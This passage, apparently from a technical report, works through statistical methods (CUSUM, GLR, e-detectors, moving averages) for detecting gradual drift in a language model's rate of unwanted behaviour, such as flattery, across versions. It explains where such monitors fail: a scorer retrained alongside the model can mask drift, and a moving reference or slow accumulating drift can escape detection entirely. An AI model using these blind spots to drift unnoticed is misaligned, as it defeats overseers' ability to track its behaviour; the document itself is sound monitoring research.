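Fresh prompts also prevent the monitor from comparing the two versions prompt by prompt if it has only the reference version's old answers. In the earlier example of pairing, this would raise the smallest increase detectable with 5,000 prompts from about 1.3 points to 1.7. After a few years, a prompt bank's questions may no longer resemble what users ask, but replacing them changes the definition of the behaviour rate. The monitor can run the old and new banks together for a while and then start a new series.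 The overlap shows how the two banks compare only for the versions tested on both, and the difference may change for later versions.

### Errors in the reference measurement

Every comparison with a fixed reference also includes the error in measuring that reference. If the monitor scores 5,000 answers from the original version, the measured rate is typically off by 0.42 points, as much as two cycles of drift, and scoring later versions does not correct it.

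Error in the original's measurement makes false alarms cluster. Suppose the monitor flags only increases and uses a threshold of 1.4 points, which should give a false alarm in 1% of cycles. If the original's measured score is 0.85 points (two standard deviations) too low, the false-alarm rate rises to about 10% per cycle. If it is 0.85 points too high, there will be almost no false alarms, but drift will take about four more cycles to produce the same measured increase. The 1% rate is an average over many possible reference measurements, but the monitor uses the same one in every cycle.

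The reference needs to be measured only once, so it makes sense to measure it more precisely than later versions. Using answers to 50,000 different prompts for the reference and 5,000 for each later version lowers the smallest increase the monitor can reliably detect from 1.7 points to about 1.3.

Collecting more answers does not remove version noise. If the original came out 1 point low by chance, later versions will tend to look 1 point too high even without drift. Averaging five early versions would reduce version noise from 1 point to 0.45, provided the noise is independent and drift has not yet begun. If the noise accumulates, averaging helps much less because later versions wander away from any fixed level, so a comparison with the original will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing is pushing the rate in one direction. The measured change is real, but it does not prove a steady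 trend.

Storing the old version's weights solves several of these problems. The developer can then give the old and new versions the same fresh prompts, on the same servers and on the same day. This restores the pairing, makes prompt reuse unnecessary and allows the monitor to measure the reference again if the first result is in doubt. The FDA asks device makers whether they have a plan for restoring devices to an earlier version if an update goes wrong, and a developer who can already do that has the weights needed for monitoring.

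An outside monitor usually loses access to the old version when the provider replaces it, and then has only the answers it saved. A regulator could ask for a copy of the weights at certification, or for continued API access to the certified version. But API access does not prove that the provider is still running the same weights. Even with its own copy, the regulator would need software and settings that reproduce the original behaviour.

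### Why the scorer must stay fixed too

All these comparisons are reliable only if the scorer applies the same standard throughout. If the developer retrains the scorer together with the model, or always uses the newest version to score its own answers, the standard can drift along with the model's behaviour. For example, training data that makes a model more flattering may also make a scorer more likely to accept flattery as normal politeness.

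The scorer described earlier, which flags 90% of answers that show the behaviour and 5% of those that don't, initially reports 13.5% for a true rate of 10%. After 25 cycles of drift, the true rate is 15%, and an unchanged scorer would report 17.75%. But if the scorer now flags only 62% of the answers that show the behaviour, it still reports about 13.5%. The drift in the scorer has cancelled the drift in the model, so a comparison with even a perfect fixed reference version would show no change.

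To detect this, the monitor can save the original answers and score them again with the current scorer. In this example, the current scorer would flag only about 10.7% of the 5,000 original answers, roughly 140 fewer than before. The answers are the same, so sampling new ones cannot explain the difference. Scoring both the original and current answers with the current scorer also shows the drift again, from 10.7% to 13.5%, although the scorer is less accurate and understates it. Saved answers take up little space, and even a monitor with only API access can collect them.

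The simplest precaution is to use a scorer whose weights the monitoring team holds, and to keep its instructions and settings unchanged. A hosted scorer is less safe because its provider can alter it without renaming it. Even a fixed scorer can score a new style of answer wrongly. Rescoring the original answers would not reveal that error, so people still need to label some of the newest answers.

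When the scorer has to be replaced, the monitor can run both the old and the new scorer on saved answers from several model versions, including the original. If the two scorers give different estimates of how much the rate has changed, human labels are needed to determine which is right.

People's standards can also change. The FDA asks whether the method for determining the correct diagnosis is the same for updates as it was for the original device. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer in which the correct answer is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. Doctors can define that diagnosis differently, and the test result is likely to influence what they do next. People who label a language model's answers may likewise get used to its style. Mixing some of the original answers in with the new ones, without saying which are which, lets the monitor check whether the labellers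 still judge the original answers as they did before.

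## Adding up evidence over many cycles

With a fixed reference version and a fixed scorer, the monitor gets a series of comparable measurements, one per version. The simplest way to use them is to set a threshold and raise an alarm whenever a new measurement exceeds it. Statisticians call this a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced it for factory quality control in the 1920s.

Suppose the starting rate in the running example is known to be exactly 10%, and the only noise is sampling noise of 0.42 points. For an average run length of 100 cycles, the line must be at 10.99%, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the starting rate. If the true rate jumps by 1 point, about half of later measurements cross the line, so the alarm comes after two cycles on average. If it jumps by 0.2 points, only 3.2% of measurements cross the line, and the average wait is 31 cycles.

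The chart is slow to detect small jumps because each decision uses only the newest measurement. Five versions in a row could measure 10.6% without an alarm, although an unchanged model would produce five measurements that high only about three times in a million. In their survey, Xie and colleagues call this "information loss". They also point out that, for a given false-alarm rate, the chart has the highest probability of detecting a change in the cycle in which it happens. It therefore suits a monitor mainly worried about large, sudden jumps.

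### How CUSUM works

CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this loss by carrying evidence over from one cycle to the next. Before starting, the monitor chooses the size of jump to look for, usually the smallest one worth catching. For each new measurement, the monitor works out how many times more probable it would be after such a jump than at the starting rate. This is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm, ℓₜ, is positive when the measurement favours a jump and negative when it favours no change. The running total is

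Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

and the monitor raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the log-likelihood ratio is

ℓₜ = (δ/σ²) × (xₜ − p₀ − δ/2)

where xₜ is the measured rate, p₀ the starting rate, δ the chosen jump and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For a jump of 0.5 points in the running example, this comes to 2.78 × (xₜ − 10.25). Any measurement above 10.25%, halfway between the two rates, increases the total. A threshold of about 2.9 gives an average run length of 100 cycles.

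In this invented series, the true rate jumps from 10% to 10.5% in the sixth cycle:

| Cycle | True rate | Measured rate | ℓₜ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.86% | −1.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 10.42% | +0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 10% | 10.28% | +0.08 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 10% | 9.70% | −1.53 | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 10.14% | −0.31 | 0 |
| 6 | 10.5% | 10.60% | +0.97 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 10.5% | 10.30% | +0.14 | 1.11 |
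| 8 | 10.5% | 10.72% | +1.31 | 2.42 |
| 9 | 10.5% | 10.16% | −0.25 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 10.5% | 10.66% | +1.14 | 3.31 (alarm) |

No single measurement reaches 10.99%, so a Shewhart chart would have raised no alarm. CUSUM raises one in the fifth cycle at the new rate, despite a low measurement in cycle 9. The last cycle in which its total was zero, here cycle 5, also gives a rough estimate of when the change began.

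The reset to zero matters because the total tends to fall by about 0.7 per cycle when nothing has changed. Without the reset, the total would be around −35 after 50 such cycles, and after a later jump it would take about 50 more cycles to get back to zero.

This total responds only to increases. A second CUSUM run in the other direction can catch decreases, but both thresholds must then be higher to keep the same average run length.

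### Average run length and worst-case delay

A fair comparison sets all methods to the same average run length and then compares their delays in detecting drift. For a single run, the average run length is the expected number of cycles before the first false alarm.

The delay depends on what happened before the change. If chance has already pushed the running total up to 2, a jump will trigger the alarm sooner than if the total is zero. In 1971, Gary Lorden defined worst-case delay as the average delay under the least favourable start date and earlier measurements. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the change begins, so it is enough to calculate the delay for a change in the first cycle.

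Lorden showed that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay as the average run length grows towards infinity. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that this holds exactly for any average run length. The result requires independent measurements and exact knowledge of their distribution before and after the change. This guarantee no longer holds if the monitor has guessed the size of the jump or the amount of noise.

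A different measure of delay can favour a different method. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible start date, while CUSUM uses only the most likely one. It calculates

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × likelihood ratio

and raises an alarm when R crosses a threshold. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, compared the two for a jump of half a standard deviation and an average run length of 100. CUSUM had a worst-case delay of 14.4 observations, against 17.4 for Shiryaev–Roberts. When the change came long after monitoring began, with a restart after each false alarm, the average delays were 13.0 and 12.5. The choice between them therefore matters much less than the choice between either one and a Shewhart chart.

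### How long a jump takes to detect

A standard approximation for CUSUM's worst-case delay is

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per cycle

The information per cycle is the average log-likelihood ratio of a measurement taken after the change. It measures how much evidence each cycle adds on average. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is larger when the distributions before and after the change are easier to tell apart. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ, it is δ²/(2σ²).

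*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows where the formula comes from. While nothing has changed, the running total repeatedly rises a little and falls back to zero. Each time, the chance that it reaches a threshold b before falling back is at most e⁻ᵇ. A false alarm therefore takes at least eᵇ of these rises on average, and each lasts at least one cycle. A threshold of ln(100), or about 4.6, guarantees an average run length of at least 100 cycles. After a change, the total rises by the information per cycle, so dividing the threshold by this figure gives roughly the number of cycles needed to detect it.

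In the running example, a jump of 1 point gives 1²/(2 × 0.18), or 2.78, units of information per cycle and a delay of about 1.7 cycles. A jump of 0.2 points is a fifth as large but gives a twenty-fifth as much information, 0.11 units per cycle, so the delay grows to about 41 cycles.

The second figure is far too high, since even the Shewhart chart takes only 31 cycles. The table compares the formula with more careful estimates for a CUSUM tuned to the actual jump, with its threshold set to give an average run length of 100.

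| Jump (points) | Formula (cycles) | Tuned CUSUM (cycles) | Shewhart chart (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41 | 15 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The formula is accurate only when the average run length is long, and 100 cycles is short when the jump is small. The guarantee treats every attempt as lasting one cycle, although many last longer, so the threshold of 4.6 is higher than necessary. For a jump of 0.2 points, that threshold would give an average run length of about 1,500 cycles and a delay of about 37. A threshold of about 2.1 is enough for an average run length of 100.

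The numerical results from Moustakides and colleagues show the same pattern. At an average run length of 100, CUSUM takes 14.4 observations to detect a jump of half a standard deviation, while the formula gives 37. For a jump of a tenth of a standard deviation, CUSUM takes 56 observations and the formula gives 921, which is slower than random alarms once every 100 cycles. For a jump of a hundredth of a standard deviation, CUSUM takes 94 observations, which is hardly better than random alarms.

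Fifteen cycles of 5,000 answers add up to 75,000, far fewer than the 356,000 per version needed to detect a 0.2-point increase in a single comparison. The two figures aren't equivalent, because CUSUM here assumes the reference rate is known exactly and, with an average run length of 100, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm in any 15 cycles. Raising the average run length to 10,000 would make false alarms rarer, but the delay in detecting the jump of half a standard deviation would grow from 14.4 observations to 48.6.

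Because the formula can be so far off, simulation is a better way to set the threshold. The monitor generates thousands of series with realistic noise and no change, runs CUSUM on each, and adjusts the threshold until the average time to a false alarm is 100 cycles. It then adds jumps of different sizes to the simulated series to measure how long CUSUM takes to detect them.

The simulation has to include version noise as well as sampling noise. If there were independent version noise of 1 point and the CUSUM in the ten-cycle example were calibrated only for sampling noise, it would give a false alarm about every 7 cycles instead of every 100. Recalibrating it for the total noise of 1.09 points restores the average of 100 cycles between false alarms, but it then takes nearly 7 cycles to detect a 1-point jump and about 39 to detect a 0.2-point jump.

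Version noise that accumulates is harder to handle. It eventually pushes the running total over any threshold, just as it eventually triggers an alarm when later versions are compared with the original. A jump also looks like another random step, and later measurements add little evidence about whether it was one.

### When the size of the change is unknown

People monitoring a model rarely know in advance how large a jump will be. A CUSUM tuned to 1 point would take about 25 cycles to detect a jump of 0.2 points, compared with 15 for one tuned to 0.2 points, because the new rate is still below the halfway mark of 10.5%, so the total tends to fall. A CUSUM tuned to 0.2 points would detect a 1-point jump in about 2.8 cycles, compared with 1.8 for one tuned to 1 point. Tuning to the smallest change that matters is therefore usually safer than tuning to a large one. Another option is to run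 several CUSUMs tuned to different sizes, with higher thresholds to offset the added chance of a false alarm.

An exponentially weighted moving average avoids choosing a size directly. Each new average combines the latest measurement with the previous average:

new average = α × latest measurement + (1 − α) × previous average

With α at 0.1, the latest version has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and so on. In the running example, this averaging reduces the sampling noise from 0.42 points to about 0.10. But it delays the signal, so ten cycles after a jump of 0.2 points, the average has risen by only 0.13. A smaller α makes small changes easier to detect but responds more slowly to large ones, so the choice of α depends on the size of change that matters most.

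The moving average can also be used in CUSUM. In the adaptive CUSUM that Ross Sparks proposed in 2000, it replaces the fixed guess about the new rate. As in the betting audit by Richter and colleagues, the average must include only measurements taken before the one being tested.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) bases this estimate on the last w measurements instead. A short window gives a poor estimate, but a long one takes time to fill with measurements from after the change. The paper's formula for the best window, which applies to long average run lengths, would give about 14 versions for a 0.2-point jump in the running example. The best length depends on the size of the jump, which is unknown, so the paper also proposes running every window length from 1 to some maximum W in parallel. Keeping the same guarantee then requires raising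 the threshold from ln(100) to ln(100 × W), which is 6.2 for five windows. The analysis still requires a gap between the normal rate and the changed rates under consideration, so the method still needs some minimum jump size.

The generalised likelihood-ratio test (GLR) tries every possible start date and, for each one, the new rate that best fits the measurements since then. With normal noise, n measurements whose average is d above the starting rate contribute

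n × d² / (2σ²)

and the test uses the largest value over all start dates. In the ten-cycle series, the largest value comes from starting at cycle 6, where the average excess is 0.49 points. This gives 3.31, the same as CUSUM, because 0.49 is almost exactly the jump that CUSUM was looking for. Unlike CUSUM, the GLR test would adapt if the jump were larger or smaller. It also reports an estimated start date and size, but its threshold has to be higher because searching through more possibilities finds more chance patterns.

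Wang and Xie explain that GLR generally needs more computation with every observation, so many systems search only a recent window. To remain efficient, this window has to be about as long as the detection delay. Computing time is a serious concern for a sensor that produces thousands of readings per second, but with one measurement per training cycle, it is negligible compared with the time needed to score 5,000 answers. A drift monitor can therefore usually search the whole series.

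The same approach works for tests that look for any kind of change. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) replaces the likelihood ratio with a small-sample estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure used in Model Equality Testing. The method compares pairs of new observations with stored reference samples, subtracts a tolerance and adds the result to a running total. In one simulated series, the spread of the data doubled after 200 observations. Ordinary CUSUM, with full knowledge of both distributions, raised an alarm at observation 212, and the kernel version raised one at 225. For language models, a running total could combine differences from the reference version that are too small to detect in any one cycle.

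### E-detectors

All the CUSUM thresholds in the running example depend on a model of the noise. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a method whose false-alarm guarantee needs no such model. The method builds on e-processes, the running totals that Richter and colleagues use to compare two versions.

The method works like a series of bets. In every cycle, a gambler puts $1 into a new bet that the rate has gone up and keeps all the earlier bets running. The bets are set up so that, while nothing has changed, the gambler's expected total is never more than the amount paid in, which is $1 per cycle. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches $100, the average time to a false alarm must be at least 100 cycles, because otherwise the gambler could expect to make a profit.

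Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose average results varied between seasons even before any lasting improvement. They assumed only that the team's average points difference was at most −1 before the change, and that no game was decided by more than 80 points. With an average run length of 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

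A drift monitor can use a simple bet that multiplies the money in each cycle by the measured rate divided by 10%. As long as the expected rate is no higher than 10%, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the guarantee holds however large the independent version noise is. The guarantee does not hold for accumulating noise, because after one version comes out high, the next is also likely to be above 10%.

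The weaker assumptions make detection slower. After a jump of 1 point, each cycle multiplies the money by only about 1.1, and it takes roughly 25 cycles to reach $100. A CUSUM that correctly allows for version noise of 1 point would take nearly 7 cycles. If the monitor can safely assume that the measured rate will never fall below 5%, it can place larger bets and reach $100 in about 16 cycles. With a long record of normal behaviour, the monitor could instead estimate the noise and use a lower threshold.

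### When a model line has few versions

Most of this theory assumes many observations. A factory can measure thousands of parts, and the basketball data covered several hundred games, but a model line may have only a few dozen versions. At GPT-4o's pace of updates, CUSUM's 15-cycle delay in detecting a 0.2-point jump would last three years, and the model might be withdrawn before the alarm.

Having few versions also leaves little history from which to learn what is normal. Much of the theory is built on the assumption that old data are plentiful, so the distribution before the change is known. If the monitor instead estimates the noise from ten earlier versions, the estimate will be at least 20% too low almost one time in four. For a CUSUM designed to detect a 1-point jump amid version noise, an estimate 20% too low cuts the average run length before a false alarm from 100 cycles to about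 35.

An error in the starting rate is even more damaging, because CUSUM adds it again in every cycle. If the reference measurement is 0.42 points too low, a typical error with 5,000 answers, a CUSUM tuned to 0.2 points would raise a false alarm after about seven cycles on average. Measuring the reference version precisely is therefore more important here than in a single comparison.

Average run length may also be the wrong target. If each cycle has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the model line ends after 50 versions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. If an investigation takes weeks of work, that may justify a stricter limit, such as a 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole series.

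Shin and colleagues describe a way to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole series by making the initial bets smaller. With 50 planned versions, the gambler could put 2 cents into a new bet each cycle, for a total of $1. If the alarm is set at $20, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, by the same inequality as in the two-version audit. A bet that starts just when the rate changes has to multiply its stake by 1,000 instead of 100, which takes about 50% more evidence. If the number of versions has no limit, the new stakes have to keep shrinking, so later changes take longer to detect.

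Scoring more answers can partly make up for having few versions. As long as sampling noise dominates, doubling the number of answers doubles the information from each cycle. When there are too few past versions to estimate version noise, a developer can estimate it by repeating training runs with new seeds, but an outside monitor would have to use an estimate from similar models.

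## How the speed of a change affects when it is caught

Most CUSUM theory concerns abrupt changes. Krieger, Pollak and Yakir (2003) observed in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression* that work on continuous monitoring usually assumed an abrupt change, while work on gradual change usually dealt with a fixed set of data. Drift needs its own analysis because the rate keeps moving away from the reference, so each new version adds more evidence than the one before.

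The latencies below were calculated by applying the theory of growing changes to the running example, not measured on a real series of language models.

### How evidence builds up under drift

Suppose the true rate rises by s points per cycle from a fixed reference rate that the monitor knows exactly, and the noise is normal and independent from version to version, with variance v. After i cycles, the rate is s × i points above the reference. The formula for a jump of that size gives (s × i)²/(2v) units of information in cycle i.

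In the running example, s is 0.2 points and sampling noise alone gives a v of 0.18. The first five cycles add 0.11, 0.44, 1.00, 1.78 and 2.78 units on average. A jump of 0.2 points would add 0.11 units in every cycle.

The sum of the first T squares is about T³/3, so

evidence after T cycles ≈ s²T³ / (6v)

Setting the evidence equal to the threshold ln A, where A is the required average run length, gives the latency, and multiplying by s gives the shift at detection:

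latency ≈ (6v × ln A / s²)^(1/3)

shift at detection ≈ (6v × s × ln A)^(1/3)

When A is 100, ln A is 4.6, so the drift in the running example takes about five cycles to detect, by which time the rate has moved by 1 point.

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that this way of calculating latency works for many kinds of growing change. In their proof, g(n) is an increasing function that gives the evidence expected after n observations. As false alarms become rarer, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches the n at which g(n) reaches ln A, and a modified CUSUM achieves this limit. Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999), in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, had already found the same limit for normal noise and evidence that grows as a power of time. The power is 1 for a jump and 3 for a linear trend,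 so the delay for a linear trend grows as the cube root of ln A.

The cube root also appears in *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression* (Hüselitz, Li and Munk, 2025), which considers n evenly spaced measurements over a fixed stretch of time. The typical distance between the alarm and the true start of the change shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n for a jump, but only in proportion to the cube root of log(n)/n for a change of slope. If we ignore the logarithm, eight times as many measurements cut this distance to an eighth for a jump and to a half for a change of slope.

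Scoring more answers has the same limited effect. With sampling noise alone, the monitor needs eight times as many answers per version, 40,000 instead of 5,000, to halve the latency from 5 cycles to 2.5. With an additional 1 point of independent version noise, those extra answers would reduce the latency only from 9.3 cycles to 8.9.

The ordinary CUSUM must be modified to follow a drift. How far the rate should have moved depends on when the drift began, so the monitor has to recalculate the evidence for every possible start date. Liang and colleagues give an example with three observations, 1, 0 and 10, and a change that grows exponentially. After two observations, the most likely start is the second, but after the third, it moves back to the first. A running total that had reset to zero would already have discarded that first observation, so the monitor has to keep the whole series.

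### Three kinds of noise and three speeds

When the noise is independent, a slower drift takes longer to detect, but the rate has shifted less by the time the alarm is raised. Halving the slope makes detection take 59% longer and reduces the shift at detection by 21%.

Accumulating version noise reverses the second result. The rate now changes in each cycle by s plus a fresh random step with variance w. Comparing with a fixed reference doesn't help, because the random steps add up in the same total as the drift. The useful evidence is in the changes from cycle to cycle, whose average has jumped from zero to s. The standard approximation that Xie and colleagues give for a jump therefore applies to those changes:

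latency ≈ 2w × ln A / s²

shift at detection ≈ 2w × ln A / s

Halving the slope now makes the latency four times as long and doubles the shift at detection.

The table gives both quantities for an average run length of 100 cycles. The accumulating case leaves out sampling noise, which matters little over long periods.

| Noise and reference | Drift of 1 point per cycle | Drift of 0.2 points | Drift of 0.02 points |
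|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, sampling noise only (v = 0.18) | 1.7 cycles, 1.7 points | 5.0 cycles, 1.0 point | 23 cycles, 0.46 points |
| Fixed reference, with 1 point of independent version noise (v = 1.18) | 3.2 cycles, 3.2 points | 9.3 cycles, 1.9 points | 43 cycles, 0.87 points |
| Accumulating version noise of 1 point (w = 1) | 9.2 cycles, 9.2 points | 230 cycles, 46 points | 23,000 cycles, no possible value |
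| Moving reference, tolerance above the drift | no bound | no bound | no bound |

In the second row, the slowest drift triggers an alarm after 0.87 points, which is less than the typical error of a single measurement, 1.09 points. The method can detect so small a drift because it combines 43 measurements, one per cycle. Those 43 cycles take nine days at Cursor's pace, but would take more than eight years at GPT-4o's five updates a year.

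In the third row, the last entry would require a shift of 460 points in a rate that cannot exceed 100%, so the drift would never provide enough evidence for an alarm. The middle entry would require a shift of 46 points, which is possible in principle, but after 230 cycles the random steps alone would typically move the rate by 15 points. A rate that starts at 10% cannot fall by 15 points, so the model of the noise would stop being accurate long before then.

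Real noise may combine both kinds, and even a small accumulating part can matter for a slow drift. If the random steps have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, a tenth of that of the independent version noise, they make little difference for a drift of 0.2 points per cycle. For a drift of 0.02 points per cycle, the accumulating part alone implies a latency of 230 cycles, by which time the shift is 4.6 points, compared with 43 cycles and 0.87 points without it. The encouraging result for slow drift therefore depends on deviations not accumulating, and so far the evidence for that is indirect.

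### How accurate the formulas are

As with jumps, the formulas are only approximate when the average run length is as short as 100 cycles. For independent noise, a plain threshold on each new measurement provides a check, because its average delay is easy to calculate. The threshold detects the three drifts after an average of 1.5, 4.4 and 19 cycles with sampling noise alone, and 2.8, 8.3 and 32 cycles with version noise as well.

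The formula therefore overstates the wait by between 13% and 36%. For a jump of 0.2 points, the corresponding formula's estimate was almost three times too high. The error is smaller here because latency depends on the cube root of the threshold, so a threshold that is higher than necessary adds much less delay. Some of the early alarms are also due to chance, since an unchanged model would have a 28% chance of a false alarm within 32 cycles.

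Chance affects when a drift is caught far more when noise accumulates. The next table compares the formula with more careful estimates for a CUSUM that is tuned to the actual drift and tracks the changes from cycle to cycle.

| Drift (points per cycle) | Formula, A = 100 | Tuned CUSUM, A = 100 | Formula, A = 1,000 | Tuned CUSUM, A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 230 | 36 | 345 | 111 |
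| 0.02 | 23,000 | 88 | 34,500 | 680 |

The slowest drift makes almost no difference to when the alarm is triggered. The alarm comes after 88 cycles, but an unchanged model would trigger one after 100 cycles on average, so 88 is less of an improvement over 23,000 than it appears. Investigating the alarm would not help much either, because after 88 cycles the drift has added 1.8 points, while the random steps have typically moved the rate by more than 9 points up or down.

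### Why a moving reference has no limit

When the reference moves and the tolerance is larger than s, waiting longer doesn't produce more evidence of drift, so there is no upper limit on how long detection can take or how far the outputs can shift before it happens.

Some monitoring methods tolerate slow changes by design. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) study factory processes whose level wanders. One of their charts compares each measurement with a forecast based on a weighted average of earlier ones. They list its ability to "maintain control over processes experiencing slow, steady changes" as an advantage. This suits a factory where slow wandering is normal, but a drift monitor needs to detect those changes.

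How well the monitor detects drift depends on how quickly its forecast adapts. Under steady drift, the forecast settles a constant distance behind the newest rate, equal to the drift per cycle divided by the weight given to the latest measurement. With a weight of 10%, a drift of 0.2 points per cycle leaves a gap of 2 points, which the monitor can detect. A drift of 0.02 points per cycle leaves a gap of only 0.2 points, however far the rate has moved in total. If each version's rate has 1 point of independent noise, an alarm threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would then trigger in only 1.6% of cycles.

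### What a stricter false-alarm limit costs

Raising the average run length from 100 to 1,000 cycles increases ln A by half. In the formula for independent noise, latency is proportional to the cube root of ln A, so it rises by about 15%. In the running example with version noise, it goes from 9.3 cycles to 10.7. At Cursor's pace, false alarms would fall from one every three weeks to one every seven months, and detecting the drift would take about seven hours longer. The limit of 350 that Louw and colleagues use and describe as typical in practice would add only 8% to the latency.

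The actual increase in delay is somewhat larger because early alarms due to chance are more common when the average run length is short. For the same drift, the delay with a plain threshold rises from 8.3 cycles to 12.2, an increase of nearly half. The increase for a method that adds up evidence should be between 15% and that figure. Using earlier measurements therefore helps more as the allowed rate of false alarms falls.

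With accumulating noise, the formula gives a 50% increase in latency. The tuned CUSUM's latency rises much more for slow drift, from 36 to 111 cycles at 0.2 points per cycle, because a stricter limit removes many of the alarms raised by chance. If investigating an alarm takes little effort, it may be reasonable to accept more false alarms from this monitor, but at 0.02 points per cycle no threshold makes the alarms very informative.

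### Total exposure before the alarm

The shift at detection describes the behaviour rate at the time of the alarm, but users have received affected answers since the drift began. Adding up the excess over all those cycles gives

total exposure ≈ sT² / 2

where T is the latency. The unit is a point-cycle, which means a rate that is 1 point too high for one cycle. If each version gives a million answers, one point-cycle is 10,000 extra answers that show the behaviour.

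With independent version noise and an average run length of 100, the three drifts produce the following exposure:

| Drift (points per cycle) | Shift at detection (points) | Total exposure (point-cycles) | Extra answers at a million per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 51,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 8.7 | 87,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.87 | 19 | 188,000 |

A drift that is ten times slower causes about 2.2 times as much total exposure, even though the alarm goes off when the outputs have shifted less than half as far. When noise accumulates, both the total exposure and the shift at the alarm get worse. By the formula, a drift of 1 point per cycle would produce about 420,000 extra answers, and a drift of 0.2 points per cycle would produce about 53 million.

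The purpose of monitoring determines whether the shift or total exposure matters more. A regulator who has certified that the rate will stay below 12% needs to know the shift. If the behaviour is harmful advice, every extra answer may harm someone, so total exposure is more relevant. Exposure also keeps growing after the alarm until the developer corrects the model, by at least 19,000 affected answers per cycle in the middle case.

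### When the slope is unknown or changes

The formulas assume that the monitor knows the slope. If not, the generalised likelihood-ratio test can estimate it by fitting a straight line from every possible start date. For a given start, let dⱼ be the measured excess over the reference in the j-th cycle. The best slope and its evidence are

slope = Σ(j × dⱼ) / Σj²

evidence = (Σ(j × dⱼ))² / (2v × Σj²)

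If five measurements are 0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.1 points above the reference, the estimated slope is 0.20 points per cycle. If sampling noise is the only source of noise, the evidence for this drift is 6.3 units. The evidence for the best-fitting jump, of 0.6 points, is 5.0 units, so the measurements are only about four times as probable under the drift as under the jump. They are fairly strong evidence that something has changed, but they don't establish whether the rate is still rising.

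In simulations, methods designed for drift perform better when the change is gradual. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared five charts and found that the likelihood-ratio chart for linear trends had the best overall performance when false alarms were very rare. At more practical false-alarm rates, a generalised moving-average chart also gave balanced protection against drifts of different sizes. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, found that the chart for drift detected linear drifts sooner than the chart for jumps over a wide range of slopes, and estimated more accurately when they began. The method of Hüselitz and colleagues runs a test for jumps alongside a test for changes of slope and can usually distinguish the two, though their demonstration used 500 measurements to establish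 a baseline.

Yakir and colleagues use a simpler method that avoids specifying the slope by taking the previous measurement as an estimate of the current excess. In theory, it reaches the same limit as one that is given the slope, but on average its evidence becomes positive only once the excess is larger than the noise. With 1.09 points of total noise, this takes more than five cycles at a drift of 0.2 points per cycle and about 54 at 0.02 points. Those 54 cycles are already more than the 43 that the formula gives for detecting the same drift with a known slope.

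The slope may also change during the drift. For example, a feedback loop in the training data could make a behaviour grow faster and faster. For exponential growth, Liang and colleagues show that latency depends on the logarithm of ln A, so a stricter false-alarm limit adds very little delay. The behaviour can still shift a lot before it is caught. If an excess of 0.02 points doubles every cycle, a monitor with independent version noise would have enough evidence by the ninth cycle, when the rate has moved by 5.1 points, about half of that in the last cycle.

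Liang and colleagues also tried their method on a real change that grew gradually. They monitored daily COVID-19 cases in Wayne County, New York City and Hamilton County from 15 June 2021, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per day. They estimated the normal level from the previous 20 days and did not specify the speed of growth. The statistic stayed near zero at first, then clearly crossed the threshold in all three places around late July. The test shows that the method can detect a growing change in noisy data, but it does not measure how long detection takes, because the true start of the wave is unknown.

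A drift can also slow down or stop. If the drift in the running example stops after five cycles, at 1 point above the reference, it has the same effect as a jump from then on. With independent version noise, the alarm would come after about 14 cycles instead of 9, but at a shift of 1 point instead of 1.9. If the change fades, detection depends on how quickly it does so. The guarantees fail if the information in each new observation falls in proportion to 1/n, because the total evidence then grows too slowly.

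### When the noise or the reference is wrong

A small error in the reference rate matters more when the drift is slow. If the reference measurement is 0.42 points too high, a drift of 0.02 points per cycle takes 21 extra cycles to make up the difference, while a drift of 0.2 points per cycle takes about two. Adding 21 cycles nearly doubles the 23 in the table. With 50,000 answers from the reference version, the typical error falls to 0.13 points, which is still almost seven cycles of the slower drift.

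*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes how a running total fails when the assumed distributions are badly wrong. If the total tends to rise before any change, the monitor needs a very high threshold to avoid constant false alarms. If it tends to fall after a change, the monitor takes a very long time to detect the change.

Drift can also shift the reference used to detect it. *The Cost of Learning under Multiple Change Points* (2026) points out that data from after an undetected change can contaminate the estimate of normal behaviour and make the next change harder to detect. If a monitor's reference is the average of all versions since the drift began, that average has moved half as far as the newest version, so the monitor measures only half the drift. This cuts the evidence to a quarter and increases latency by at least 59%.

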